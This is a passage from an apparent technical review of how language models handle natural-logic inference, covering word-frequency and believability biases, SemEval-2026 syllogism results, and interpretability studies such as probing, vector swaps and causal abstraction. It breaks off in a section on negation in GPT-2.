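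Another approach is to give the model the word relations it needs. *Semantic Abstraction for Natural Language Inference* (Torres-Moreno and Hermosillo-Valadez, 2025) added relations from ConceptNet, such as "a dog is an animal", to the prompt. This improved accuracy on NLI by about 10% for some models, mainly on non-entailments, which suggests that some errors come from the word relations and not from the logic. But the method treats a change to a more specific word as a sign of non-entailment. That is correct in upward contexts but wrong after "no", so on downward items the added information would encourage the same shortcut that BERT used.

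### Leaving the logic to a prover

A hybrid system uses the language model only to translate the sentences and leaves the reasoning to a program. This should help a great deal if the model is weak at applying rules, but make little difference if it is weak at understanding the sentences.

Bao and colleagues found large gains on their set of 44 problems.

| Model | Answering directly | Translating for a solver |
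|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-coder 32B | 59% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 62% | 89% |
| Llama3-8B | 49% | 74% |

So the open models could read most of the rules correctly but had trouble applying them. Their remaining errors came largely from faulty translations.

Zephyr's results with Prover9 on monotonicity items were much worse, and Noble and colleagues suspect that its formulas often failed to connect the two sentences. If a model translates "No dogs ran" and "No puppies ran" using unrelated symbols for dogs and puppies, the prover can't derive the second sentence from the first without a formula stating that all puppies are dogs. When Zephyr added formulas for world knowledge, Prover9 proved 50.0% of the entailments, up from 16.7%, but it also accepted many more invalid inferences. Bao and colleagues' problems avoided this difficulty because they used fixed sentence templates and stated every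 rule needed for the answer. In natural logic, the system also has to supply the relations between words, and a prover can't correct them if the language model gets them wrong.

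## Believability and word frequency as substitutes for validity

Hypothesis-only cues come from the habits of the people who wrote NLI datasets. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) points out that pretraining can have a similar effect, because a model trained on a great deal of text can often predict whether a hypothesis is true without using the premise. Pretraining also teaches a model how common each word is, which roughly indicates how general the word is. Both cues are available even to a model that was never trained on NLI labels.

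### Attestation bias

*Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (McKenna, Li et al., 2023) describes an attestation bias, in which a model is more likely to say that a premise entails a hypothesis if the hypothesis probably appeared in its training text, whatever the premise. The paper tests LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B on part of the Levy/Holt dataset. Both sentences in each pair mention the same two things, and the inference holds in only one direction. For example, "India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice", but not the reverse. Each prompt contained four solved examples, because the models did badly without them.

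True hypotheses often do follow from their premises, so a link between truth and "entailment" answers would prove little by itself. McKenna and colleagues separated the two in three steps:

1. They asked each model whether the hypothesis on its own was true, false or unknown, and counted it as attested if the model answered "true".
2. They replaced the verb phrase in the premise with a random one. "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" became "George Bush resided in Texas", which doesn't entail "George Bush is a politician from Texas".
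3. They compared how often the model still answered "entailment" for attested hypotheses and for the rest.

Almost every "entailment" answer in the last step is a mistake, although a manual check found that 9.6% of the new premises happened to entail the hypothesis. When the hypothesis was attested, LLaMA was 1.9 times as likely to give this answer, GPT-3.5 2.2 times and PaLM 2.0 times. LLaMA and PaLM were only pretrained, so the bias doesn't depend on training to follow instructions. Telling the models to ignore prior knowledge made little difference.

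To see how much this affected ordinary scores, the researchers split the original items by whether attestation gives the right answer. They also replaced the names with labels such as "location X", which makes remembered facts harder to recognise. In the table, a random classifier scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100.

| Model | Attestation right | Attestation wrong | Attestation right, names replaced | Attestation wrong, names replaced |
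|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 65.5 | 8.1 | 52.1 | 34.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.0 | 10.8 | 67.1 | 18.8 |
| PaLM-540B | 79.1 | 31.5 | 58.1 | 46.6 |

A model that relied on attestation alone would fail every item in the "wrong" groups. All three models scored above chance on those items, so they must have used the premise to some extent. Replacing the names narrowed the gap for every model.

Attestation bias probably explains few of the failures on natural logic tests. A sentence like "The three children are not holding plants" doesn't describe an event that a model could have read about, so the model has no fact to recall. Word frequency is a more likely explanation.

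### Word frequency

McKenna and colleagues also found that models answered "entailment" more readily when the hypothesis had a more common verb phrase than the premise. When the premises were random and the names were replaced, this difference in frequency made a wrong "entailment" answer 1.6 times as likely for LLaMA, 1.8 times for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 times for PaLM.

In *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025) studied the same cue in newer models. They calculated the average frequency of the verbs in each sentence using WordFreq, a library that combines word counts from several kinds of text. In Levy/Holt's entailments, hypotheses had more frequent verbs than premises (averages of 24.3 and 10.0, on a scale where only the comparison matters). In the non-entailments, hypotheses had less frequent verbs than premises (6.5 and 8.4). MultiNLI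 had the same pattern, but the differences were much smaller.

They then divided Levy/Holt into items where the more frequent verb points to the right answer and items where it points to the wrong one. They tested four models before and after fine-tuning on a set of inferences built from relations between verbs. The scores are areas under the curve (AUC), which measure how well a model's confidence separates entailments from non-entailments.

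| Model | Frequency right, before | Frequency wrong, before | Frequency right, after | Frequency wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 74.0 | 61.7 | 85.2 | 62.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 73.5 | 65.0 | 80.8 | 62.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 65.3 | 57.2 | 83.6 | 58.8 |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 84.3 | 70.6 | 85.3 | 69.7 |

Fine-tuning widened the gap for all four models. Cheng and colleagues concluded that it strengthened the models' reliance on frequency and weakened their ability to reason in the opposite direction. The scores support the first claim better than the second. The three smaller models gained 7 to 18 points where frequency gives the right answer, but no model's score moved by more than three points where frequency gives the wrong one. Fine-tuning on MultiNLI widened the gap less, from 12.3 to 13.4 points for LLaMA-3-8B and from 8.5 to 12.2 for DeepSeek.

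The fine-tuning set included false hypotheses that were validly entailed, so a model couldn't learn from it to judge entailment by whether the hypothesis was true. But the verbs in those hypotheses were almost six times as frequent as the verbs in their premises, so a model could still learn to use word frequency as a cue.

The two groups contain different verb pairs, so the comparison between them isn't perfectly controlled. Pairs in which the more general verb is unusually rare may be harder for other reasons, such as a model having learned less about rare verbs.

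### Why frequency should mislead after "no"

General words tend to be more common because they fit more situations. Anyone who whispers is talking, but people also talk in many other ways. Cheng and colleagues checked this on verb pairs from WordNet and found an average frequency of 12.2 for the general verbs and 4.1 for the specific ones. Accepting the sentence with the more common word therefore usually gives the right answer in upward contexts.

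Like sentence length, word frequency stays the same when "some" becomes "no", so this cue should usually give the wrong answer in downward contexts. Neither study reports separate scores for downward contexts, so this is an inference. If it is right, a prompted model could make the same mistakes as BERT on negated sentences without having learned them from NLI data.

The more general word in a pair is sometimes the less common one. For example, "mammal" is much less common than "dog." Researchers could use such pairs to find out whether a model follows frequency or generality. Every inference in the table is valid.

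| Premise | Hypothesis | Answer if the model follows generality | Answer if the model follows frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some puppies ran | Some dogs ran | entailment | entailment |
| Some dogs ran | Some mammals ran | entailment | non-entailment |
| No dogs ran | No puppies ran | non-entailment | non-entailment |
| No mammals ran | No dogs ran | non-entailment | entailment |

A model that got only the first and last rows right would probably be relying on word frequency. The test would also need to include each pair in both orders, as MoNLI does.

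### Content effects on syllogisms

A content effect is a change in judgments of validity caused by how believable the conclusion is. Researchers usually measure it with syllogisms, which have two premises and a conclusion. Akinfaderin and Diallo (2026), in *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, give an example that is valid but unbelievable. In slightly simpler words:

- Some fish are penguins.
- All penguins are birds.
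- Therefore, some birds are fish.

The first premise is false, but if both premises were true, the conclusion would have to be true. The argument also contains an ordinary upward replacement. Given "All penguins are birds", we can replace "penguins" with the more general word "birds", so "Some fish are penguins" entails "Some fish are birds", which means the same as the conclusion.

The organisers of SemEval-2026 Task 11, a competition on this problem, give an example that is invalid but believable. Simplified, it is:

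- Not all canines are fish.
- No fish are mammals.
- Therefore, every canine is a mammal.

The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow from the premises. If "lizard" replaces "canine" throughout, both premises are true and the conclusion is false. A model that judged arguments by their conclusions would reject the penguin argument and accept the canine one.

In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) tested Chinchilla, GPT-3.5 and three versions of PaLM 2 on newly written problems, whose answers the models couldn't have memorised. On syllogisms, all five models were more accurate when valid arguments had believable conclusions and invalid arguments had unbelievable ones. Their main error was accepting invalid arguments with believable conclusions. Most of the models distinguished valid from invalid arguments better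 when the conclusions were unbelievable.

The size of the effect depended on the task. In an easy task, models completed sentences such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then...". Content made no detectable difference to their accuracy, although they tended to be less confident when the right answer was unbelievable. In a harder task, the Wason selection task, models chose which two of four cards to turn over to check a rule. They did better with realistic rules, such as one about the drinking age, than with arbitrary rules about letters and numbers, though for two of the five models the advantage was only marginally significant.

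Solved examples improved accuracy a little but didn't remove the content effects. Written reasoning sometimes helped more, and it raised strong models' accuracy on arbitrary and nonsense versions of the Wason task. But in a small comparison by Akinfaderin and Diallo, adding worked reasoning to the examples in the prompt raised Llama 4 Maverick's content effect from 3.8 to 10.1 points on the SemEval competition's measure.

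### SemEval-2026 Task 11

SemEval is an annual series of competitions in language processing. A 2026 task asked systems to judge whether syllogisms were valid, regardless of how plausible they were. The first subtask was in English, and others added irrelevant premises or eleven more languages.

The organisers sorted the items into four groups: valid and plausible, valid and implausible, invalid and plausible, and invalid and implausible. The content effect is the average of four differences in accuracy. Two compare plausible with implausible items of the same validity, and two compare valid with invalid items of the same plausibility. The ranking used the formula

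score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect)).

In *dutirshlee at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on syllogisms in which abstract placeholders replaced the real-world terms. The model reached 96.34% accuracy with a content effect of 2.15. Its score, which is accuracy divided by 1 + ln(1 + content effect), was 44.9.

Several other entries also left the decision to language models. Chowdhury, Pavlovich and colleagues (2026), in *AbstractReasoner at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, fine-tuned Phi-4 on written reasoning and symbolic versions of the arguments. *SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes small models trained on a mix of ordinary language and logical notation. Akinfaderin and Diallo took a majority vote among five combinations of model and prompt.

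Other systems used a language model to identify an argument's structure and a program to decide its validity. Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, looked up the structure in a list of the 24 classically valid forms. Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, had Qwen3-4B translate each sentence into a formula for the theorem prover Prover9. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a similar approach that reduces arguments to an abstract structure. Akinfaderin and Diallo's full system called the solver Z3 only when the models' vote split three to two.

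| System | What decides validity | Accuracy | Content effect | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | fine-tuned model | 96.3% | 2.15 | 44.9 |
| Akinfaderin and Diallo, vote only | five prompted models | 93.4% | 3.39 | 39.1 |
| Chowdhury and colleagues | fine-tuned model | – | – | 31.2 |
| *SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* | fine-tuned small model | – | – | 27.8 |
| Kartáč and colleagues, Qwen3-4B alone | prompted small model | 84.2% | 14.67 | 22.4 |
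| Fu and colleagues | list of valid forms | 100% | 0 | 100 |
| Akinfaderin and Diallo, full system | models, with Z3 on close votes | 94.3% | 2.85 | 41.9 |
| Kartáč and colleagues, full system | Prover9 | 95.3% | 3.21 | 39.1 |

These scores aren't strictly comparable. Akinfaderin and Diallo's are averages over five parts of the released data, and Chowdhury and colleagues' score and the one for Qwen3-4B alone also come from held-out training data. The score for Qwen3-4B alone is calculated from the formula because the 11.25 printed in the paper doesn't match the accuracy and content effect reported there. Still, one system that used a program to decide validity got a perfect score, while Li and colleagues' fine-tuned model scored higher than the other two systems that used such a program.

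Kartáč and colleagues also tested where a small model goes wrong. On their validation items, Qwen3-4B scored 84% when it judged the arguments directly, and Prover9 scored 96% using Qwen3-4B's translations. When the model had to judge the translated formulas, it scored 79%. It could evidently represent the arguments well enough, but it was much worse at working out what followed from them.

### What the competition's score measures

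When accuracy is near 100%, a single error can lower the score sharply. Li and colleagues report that a commercial model answered 190 of the 191 test items correctly (99.48%) but scored only 57.7. Correcting the one wrong answer raised its score to 100. One error lowers accuracy in one of the four groups, and the formula counts the resulting imbalance as a content effect.

Kartáč and colleagues calculated how large a content effect to expect by chance from a model that is equally accurate in all four groups. If its accuracy is a and each group has N items, the expected value is about

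200 × √(a(1 − a) / (πN)).

The test set had about 48 items per group, so an unbiased model with 98% accuracy would have an average content effect of about 2.3. An unbiased model with the same accuracy as Li and colleagues' model would average 3.1, more than the 2.15 they measured. Only four of the 35 systems on the leaderboard had a content effect significantly larger than an unbiased model would, and one or two would be expected to cross the 95% threshold by chance.

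The content effect also counts errors unrelated to believability. When Akinfaderin and Diallo used Z3 to decide every case, it was still 26.3, even though Z3 doesn't use the meanings of words. Accuracy was about 98% on invalid arguments but 52% on valid ones, because a mistake in translating a valid argument usually makes the proof fail. Among arguments of the same validity, accuracy on plausible and implausible ones differed by at most 3.4 points.

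The group scores for the five-model vote show more clearly how much believability mattered. On valid arguments, the vote was right 95.9% of the time when the conclusion was believable and 96.0% when it wasn't. On invalid arguments, the figures were 90.2% and 91.9%. On average, believability made the vote only 0.8 percentage points more likely to call an argument valid. Some of the prompts explicitly warned about this bias, and individual models may have been more affected than the vote. But the large content effects in the older models that Lampinen and colleagues tested evidently aren't inevitable.

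Some apparent errors also came from disagreement about the right answer. Kartáč and colleagues traced 10 of their system's 21 validation errors to wrong labels. Others depended on how to read sentences such as "It is not true that any flower is a plant". Their system interpreted this as "not all flowers are plants", but the task's labels were based on the reading "no flowers are plants".

### Is a content effect a shortcut?

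Believability is often useful evidence. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to rely on it because most of the text they have to predict is believable. Another possibility is that models copied the errors of the people who wrote that text.

Relying on believability can be the best policy for a system whose logical judgments are unreliable. Suppose that 90% of the arguments with believable conclusions that it encounters are valid, and that its logical judgments are right 80% of the time. If it judges such an argument invalid, the odds that the argument is valid are 9 × 0.2 / 0.8 = 2.25 to 1, a probability of 69%, so it should overrule its judgment. If its judgments were right 95% of the time, the probability would be only 32%, and it should accept its judgment.

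On this account, models both reason unreliably and use a shortcut, and content effects should be largest on hard problems. That fits Lampinen and colleagues' results, where content mattered little for simple comparisons but a great deal for syllogisms. But a model with no logical rule would also rely on believability, so the pattern doesn't prove that the models had one.

A model might also be judging whether the hypothesis is true, not whether it follows from the premise. Levy/Holt questions take the form "Given [premise], is it true that [hypothesis]?", and someone who knows that the hypothesis is true could reasonably say yes. However, the models that McKenna and colleagues tested hardly changed their answers when told to ignore prior knowledge, which counts against this explanation.

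A content effect can still be a shortcut, because judging arguments by whether their conclusions are believable works well on ordinary text but fails when a test pairs valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions or invalid arguments with believable ones. Believability is the wrong evidence for whether a conclusion follows from its premises, even if it is useful elsewhere.

### Nonsense and swapped words

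Nonsense words can help show whether believability is overriding a logical rule or filling in for a missing one. A model that has the rule should do well when the content is neither believable nor unbelievable. Lampinen and colleagues found that the medium-sized PaLM 2 model relied more on content than on logic with real words, but was fairly sensitive to validity with nonsense words. Content therefore seems to have overridden an ability the model has. Chinchilla also relied on content with real words, but it tended to call every nonsense argument valid, so there is little sign that it had a rule to override.

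Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025), in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used a similar design for inferences about obligation and permission. They wrote versions that agreed with common sense, contradicted it or used invented words, such as "It is not obligatory to flibbertigibbet". They found content effects here too, so these effects aren't confined to syllogisms. Even the best models were sometimes inconsistent on basic steps, such as inferring that an obligatory action is permitted.

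Swapping real names changes a sentence less drastically because its words are still familiar. McKenna and colleagues did this with the Levy/Holt dataset and measured recall, the share of real entailments a model accepted.

| Names in the sentences | LLaMA-65B | GPT-3.5 | PaLM-540B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.4% | 92.3% | 76.2% |
| Labels such as "location X" | 66.9% | 75.7% | 50.8% |
| Random rare names | 63.8% | 66.5% | 58.7% |
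| Random common names | 53.7% | 55.3% | 52.4% |

The swaps didn't change which inferences were valid, but with common names GPT-3.5 missed about 40% of the entailments it would otherwise have accepted. High recall on the original sentences was therefore partly due to memorized facts. The replacement names also affected the results, since all three models did worse with common names than with rare ones. McKenna and colleagues concluded that the more often something appears in a model's training data, the worse the model becomes at drawing new inferences about it.

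Nonsense words need more care in a monotonicity test because no one can tell whether a "wug" is a kind of "blicket". One version of the test could state the relation, as in "All wugs are blickets. No blickets ran. Therefore, no wugs ran." Another version could add an adjective, since "No wugs ran" entails "No small wugs ran" whatever a wug is. A model could then use sentence length as a cue, however. If a model got the direction of entailment wrong on both versions, neither the believability of the conclusion nor the frequency of the nouns could explain the error.

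## What the models compute internally

The same score can come from different computations. BERT may have failed MoNLI's negated items because it had no step that reverses the word relation, or because some other process overrode that step. A model with a high score may have learned the rule or a cue that happens to fit the test. Better test items can rule out some of these explanations, but researchers can check the explanations more directly by examining the model's internal states.

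A model's internal states are vectors, or lists of numbers. BERT represents each input word as 768 numbers and revises them in each of its 12 layers. A small classifier then uses the last layer's vectors to choose a label. Researchers use probes to read information from the model's vectors, and interventions to change the vectors and test whether the answer depends on that information.

### Probing for polarity

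Rozanova, Ferreira and colleagues (2021), in *Decomposing Natural Logic Inferences for Neural NLI*, probed separately for the polarity of the context and the relation between the swapped words, which together determine the right answer. Their dataset, NLI-XY, combines contexts such as "I did not eat any ___ for breakfast" with word pairs such as "fruit" and "raspberries". The probes' training and test items shared no contexts or word pairs, so a probe couldn't succeed by memorizing them.

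The probes were linear classifiers that took the vectors of the two swapped words as input. Because even a simple probe can memorise its training items, the researchers also trained each one on random labels. They reported the probe whose accuracy on the real labels most exceeded its accuracy on the random ones.

| Model | Polarity probe | Word-relation probe | Accuracy on NLI-XY |
|---|---|---|---|
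| RoBERTa, trained on MultiNLI | 59% | 84% | 59.0% |
| RoBERTa, then HELP | 84% | 76% | 80.7% |
| BART, trained on MultiNLI | 70% | 64% | 60.6% |
| BART, then HELP | 73% | 70% | 79.3% |
| BERT, trained on SNLI | 73% | 51% | 49.1% |
| BERT, then HELP | 73% | 51% | 44.8% |

Always choosing the most common class would give about 51% for polarity and 40% for the word relation. The MultiNLI-trained RoBERTa therefore represented the word relation well and polarity hardly at all, at least in a form that a linear probe could detect from these two words. After training on HELP, the model's polarity probe score rose by 25 points and its accuracy on the task rose by almost 22.

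RoBERTa's original score of 59.0% on the task is hard to interpret by itself, because a model that always answered "non-entailment" would score 59.5% on the test items, and one that identified every word relation correctly but ignored polarity would score 60.2%. The pattern of errors distinguishes the two. Rozanova and colleagues sorted the errors by context and word pair and found that the models trained on MultiNLI consistently treated downward contexts as upward.

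They concluded that clearer polarity information goes with better performance on natural logic. RoBERTa's results support this, but the other models' results don't. BART's score on the task rose by almost 19 points, while its polarity probe's score rose by only three. BERT's polarity probe scored 14 points higher than the original RoBERTa's, yet BERT did worse on the task, perhaps because it represented the word relations poorly. A model can evidently contain polarity information without using it effectively.

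### Whether the models use the information

In *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Neural NLI Models*, Rozanova, Valentino and Freitas (2023) changed models' inputs to find out what information the models use. They kept a word pair fixed and moved it to a different context, which reversed the right answer in 14,270 cases and left it unchanged in 20,910. They also kept the context fixed and changed the word pair. A good model should respond strongly to changes that alter the right answer and weakly to other changes.

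RoBERTa did respond to word relations. Changing the word pair had an average effect on its predictions of 0.61 when the right answer changed and 0.34 when it didn't. But changing the context had about the same effect whether or not the right answer changed. Another RoBERTa, trained on several more NLI datasets, had some of the highest benchmark scores in the study but was no more sensitive to context, so it had not learned the missing rule from the additional ordinary data. Training on HELP made both RoBERTa and BART much more sensitive to context but lowered their benchmark scores.

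These experiments show what the models respond to, but not where or how they process it. In the companion study *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023), Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues tried to remove polarity from the final vector that the classifier reads. They trained a linear probe to detect polarity, deleted the direction it relied on, and repeated this with new probes until they could no longer detect polarity. If the classifier needed polarity, its accuracy should then have dropped.

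Deleting polarity from the representations of the RoBERTa trained on HELP cut the polarity probe's accuracy from 87.7% to 41.4%, but the model's accuracy on NLI-XY stayed at about 79.7%. Deleting the word relation, or both features, made no difference to NLI-XY accuracy either. Taken at face value, this would mean that the model used neither polarity nor the word relation, which together determine the answer.

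The researchers therefore repeated the procedure with the correct label itself. The probes could no longer detect the label, but RoBERTa's accuracy fell by only 1.6 points. A classifier can't choose the right label without information about it, so the procedure must have left some usable information behind. It deletes few directions from a very large vector because there are only two or three classes to detect, and the vector probably stores the same information in several ways. Keeping only three randomly chosen directions was sometimes enough for full accuracy. A null result from this method is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores polarity.

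Rozanova and colleagues then did the opposite and kept only the directions that the probes had selected. Accuracy rose quickly when they kept the directions for the correct label, for the word relation, or for the relation and polarity together. It rose not much faster with the directions for polarity alone than with random ones. The researchers considered this inconclusive, and it could hardly have been conclusive, because the answer depends on both polarity and the word relation. Even a model that used polarity perfectly would have little information about the answer if only polarity remained.

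### Swapping vectors inside BERT

Geiger and colleagues used a more precise intervention in their MoNLI study. They started from their short algorithm for MoNLI, which finds the relation between the swapped words, stores it in a variable called *lexrel*, and reverses the relation if the sentences contain "not".

If BERT works this way, one of its vectors should serve the same function as *lexrel*. The researchers considered 36 possible locations, the 12 layers above each of three positions: the swapped word in the premise, the swapped word in the hypothesis, and the start-of-input marker that the classifier reads. Probes could recover the word relation from 34 of the 36 locations, so probing hardly narrowed the search.

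The researchers then copied a vector from one input into another. Suppose that BERT is processing "They did not plant trees" and "They did not plant elms". The hypothesis has the more specific word, and "not" reverses the relation, so the right answer is "entailment". A test swap goes as follows:

1. Run BERT on a different pair, "We saw pugs" and "We saw dogs", and save the vector above "dogs" at the third layer. In this pair the hypothesis has the more general word.
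2. Run BERT on the sentences about trees again, but replace the third-layer vector above "elms" with the saved one.
3. Let the remaining layers finish and read the answer.

In the algorithm, the same swap would change *lexrel* from "more specific" to "more general". The "not" in the example about trees would still reverse the new value, so the answer should become "neutral". If BERT still outputs "entailment", the relevant information must be elsewhere.

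Swaps that should not change the answer are just as important. Suppose the saved vector comes from "We saw dogs" and "We saw pugs", where the hypothesis also has the more specific word. The answer should remain "entailment". If the vector encoded only the word "pugs", BERT would be comparing trees with pugs and might well answer "neutral". The first swap alone can't rule this out, because BERT could also answer "neutral" when comparing trees with dogs.

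Geiger and colleagues tried random swaps at all 36 places and chose the most promising one, the third layer above the hypothesis word. They then made about 7 million swaps there, one for every ordered pair of MoNLI's 2,678 items. Doing the same at every place would have taken hundreds of millions of swaps.

They then looked for groups of items in which every swap, in both directions, gave the answer the algorithm predicts. They found separate groups of 98, 63, 47 and 37 items. A group of 98 requires over 9,500 successful swaps. If swaps had random effects, even one group larger than 20 would be extremely unlikely.

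The four groups together contain 245 items, or 9% of the dataset. This is a lower bound, because the search wasn't guaranteed to find the largest groups and BERT may store the relation in different places for different items. But the group of 98 items contains only 13 of MoNLI's 69 specific nouns. The researchers took this as a sign that the group is a coherent region of meaning. It could also mean that the vectors carried information about particular nouns, and that swaps worked best between similar ones.

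This experiment used the BERT that had received extra training on MoNLI's negated items and scored 90.0% on new nouns, not the SNLI-trained BERT that scored 2.2%. The result is therefore evidence about what BERT can learn. It doesn't show whether the failing model had a reversal step that something else suppressed. Running the same swaps on the failing model could help answer that question. If that model ignores "not", its answers should follow the swapped-in relation without reversing it.

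### From swaps to causal abstraction

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) turned this experiment into a general method in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*. The researcher proposes an algorithm, looks for parts of the network that might correspond to its variables, and tests them with swaps. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network.

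In their arithmetic example, a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it adds the first two and then adds the third to the result. For the input 1, 2, 3, the output is 6. If we replace the network's internal sum of the first two numbers with the one from the input 4, 5, 6, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. A network that added the numbers in some other order might have no part that produces 12 when swapped.

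The researchers applied the method to the sentences with two quantifiers that earlier networks had struggled with. BERT scored 88.5% on them, compared with 46.3% for an LSTM. The algorithm was a tree of natural logic steps that compares the two sentences phrase by phrase. One step, for instance, works out how the objects of the two sentences relate. For each step, they ran up to a million swaps among 1,000 items that the network had answered correctly.

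For most steps, BERT matched the algorithm on a substantial group of items, while the LSTM's groups were much smaller. The best match for the relation between the two objects was at BERT's fourth layer, above the adjective in the premise. Probes could detect this relation almost everywhere, but swaps had the predicted effect in only a few places. BERT had therefore learned part of the phrase-by-phrase procedure. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) proposes training BERT to represent these relations fully, on the hypothesis that it would then solve the task perfectly.

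### Searching for the right directions

Swapping whole vectors can miss a variable that shares its neurons with other variables. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a two-neuron network that answers "true" only if two inputs, p and q, are both true. The network checks whether the neurons' values add up to more than 1.8.

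| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p false, q true | −0.34 | 0.94 | 0.60 | false |
| p true, q true | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | true |
| Top row, with neuron 1 from the row below | 0.60 | 0.94 | 1.54 | false |

If neuron 1 stood for p, the swap in the last row would make p true, and the answer would be "true". The swap fails because each neuron holds a mixture of p and q. Rotating the axes by 20 degrees separates p from q, and swapping along the new axis for p gives the right answer.

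Distributed alignment search finds such rotations automatically. It leaves the network unchanged and adjusts the rotation until swaps along the new axes match the algorithm as often as possible. The researchers applied the method to a BERT model that solved MoNLI perfectly after being fine-tuned on MultiNLI and then on MoNLI. At the ninth layer they found one set of 256 directions for the word relation and another for negation, and swaps along them matched the algorithm 100% of the time. When the researchers instead searched for groups of individual neurons, the best match at any layer they tested was 60%.

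This is a far better match than in the 2020 experiment, but the figure is the best of three runs and comes from the same data that the search used to choose the rotation. A rival algorithm, which stores only the identity of the premise's word and computes everything else in the last step, also matched BERT on up to 96% of swaps at the same layer.

Geiger and colleagues then examined the directions for the word relation and found that they split almost completely into two parts, one for each word's identity. Swaps based on this split still matched up to 98% of the time. The directions therefore stored the two words, which later layers could compare, and not the relation itself. In another network, trained to judge whether two pairs of objects had the same relation, the directions for "these two are equal" did not split this way.

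BERT may still compute the relation later, but the finding doesn't show whether the model compares the words by a general rule or looks up what it has learned about each pair. BERT's success on nouns it had never seen under negation favours a general rule, although that evidence comes from a differently trained model.

### Can any network match any algorithm?

The more freedom the search has in mapping the network to an algorithm, the weaker the evidence a match provides. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that with no limit on the mapping, almost any network can be matched to any algorithm. The proof assumes, roughly, that different inputs lead to different internal states and that the rest of the network can produce every possible output.

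If every input leaves a distinct internal state, a sufficiently complex mapping can identify the input from the state and look up the value that the algorithm would have at that point. After a swap, it can also produce a state that makes the network give the required answer. The match then comes from the mapping, so it isn't evidence about how the network works.

The experiments confirmed this. In one task, models had to complete sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with the right name. With flexible mappings, language models with random weights matched an algorithm for this task on 100% of swaps, though they couldn't do the task at all. On a task about equality, randomly weighted networks scored over 80%.

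The theorem doesn't apply to linear mappings such as rotations, the only kind the MoNLI search used. Sutter and colleagues accept this but point out that restricting the search to linear mappings assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is evidence that they don't always do so. More complex mappings could find information stored in other ways, but there is no principled way to decide how much complexity is too much.

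Another reply is to run the same search on an untrained network. Geiger and colleagues had done this for their equality task. The search failed on small random networks but did better when the network had far more neurons than inputs, so even rotations can exploit random structure if there is enough of it. They report no such check for the MoNLI model. Sutter and colleagues also found that the mapping needed for a perfect match became simpler as language models trained, which suggests comparing how simple a mapping each network needs, not just whether one exists.

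The objection applies least to the original MoNLI swaps, which moved whole vectors and used no learned mapping, but those swaps also gave the weaker result. The strongest evidence that BERT contains the complete algorithm comes from the method that learned a mapping and so had more freedom to find a match.

### Syllogisms and world knowledge

Other researchers look for circuits, small sets of components responsible for a behaviour. The components are usually attention heads, which move information between words, and the blocks of neurons that process each word separately. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2025), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, studied how models complete syllogisms such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". They found a circuit that suppresses the repeated middle term, B, which leaves C as the answer. The circuit was necessary and sufficient for completing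 the forms of syllogism on which the models did reasonably well.

When the syllogisms contained real words, other attention heads that carry world knowledge also influenced the answer. This fits the idea that a content effect can arise when a fairly general procedure competes with another process in the same model. But the procedure may not be very logical. In this syllogism, only C has appeared just once, so a model could complete it by suppressing repeated terms, without using the meaning of "all".

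In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Valentino and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce models' bias towards judging plausibility instead of validity. They used activation steering, which adds a vector to a model's internal state as it runs, and derived the vector by contrasting internal states. A fixed vector reduced the bias in some models but not in others. Adjusting the vector to each input improved accuracy by up to 15 percentage points.

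If a simple change to a model's internal computation makes it more accurate, the model probably already had some of the information it needed. This supports the view that believability can override logic, not just substitute for logic the model lacks. The support is weaker when the change is adjusted to each input, because that method relies on stored examples, which may supply part of the answer.

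Research on multi-step questions offers a clearer case of a correct process that fails to finish. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of questions that require a model to identify one thing to find another, such as the birthplace of a film's director. Biran and colleagues found that models often failed because they identified the director too late, when few layers remained for the next step. Copying the state from a later layer back into an earlier one corrected some of these errors. The models had the knowledge but ran out of layers in which to use it, as the unreliable-reasoning explanation predicts.

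Pan and colleagues also describe internal evidence of shortcuts on such questions. Yang and colleagues found that a model's internal states represent the intermediate answer when it reasons through the steps, but not when it takes a shortcut. Without the shortcuts, performance fell by nearly a factor of three. A similar test for natural logic would check whether a model that gets a double negation right represents the direction after each "not".

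### Negation in GPT-2

The study by Zhou and colleagues is the most direct evidence that a shortcut can suppress correct processing of negation. Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, looked for the components that process negation in GPT-2 Small, using 12,000 pairs of sentence openings with and without a negation. They measured the effect of negation on a target word t as

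score = log P(t | affirmative opening) − log P(t | negated opening).

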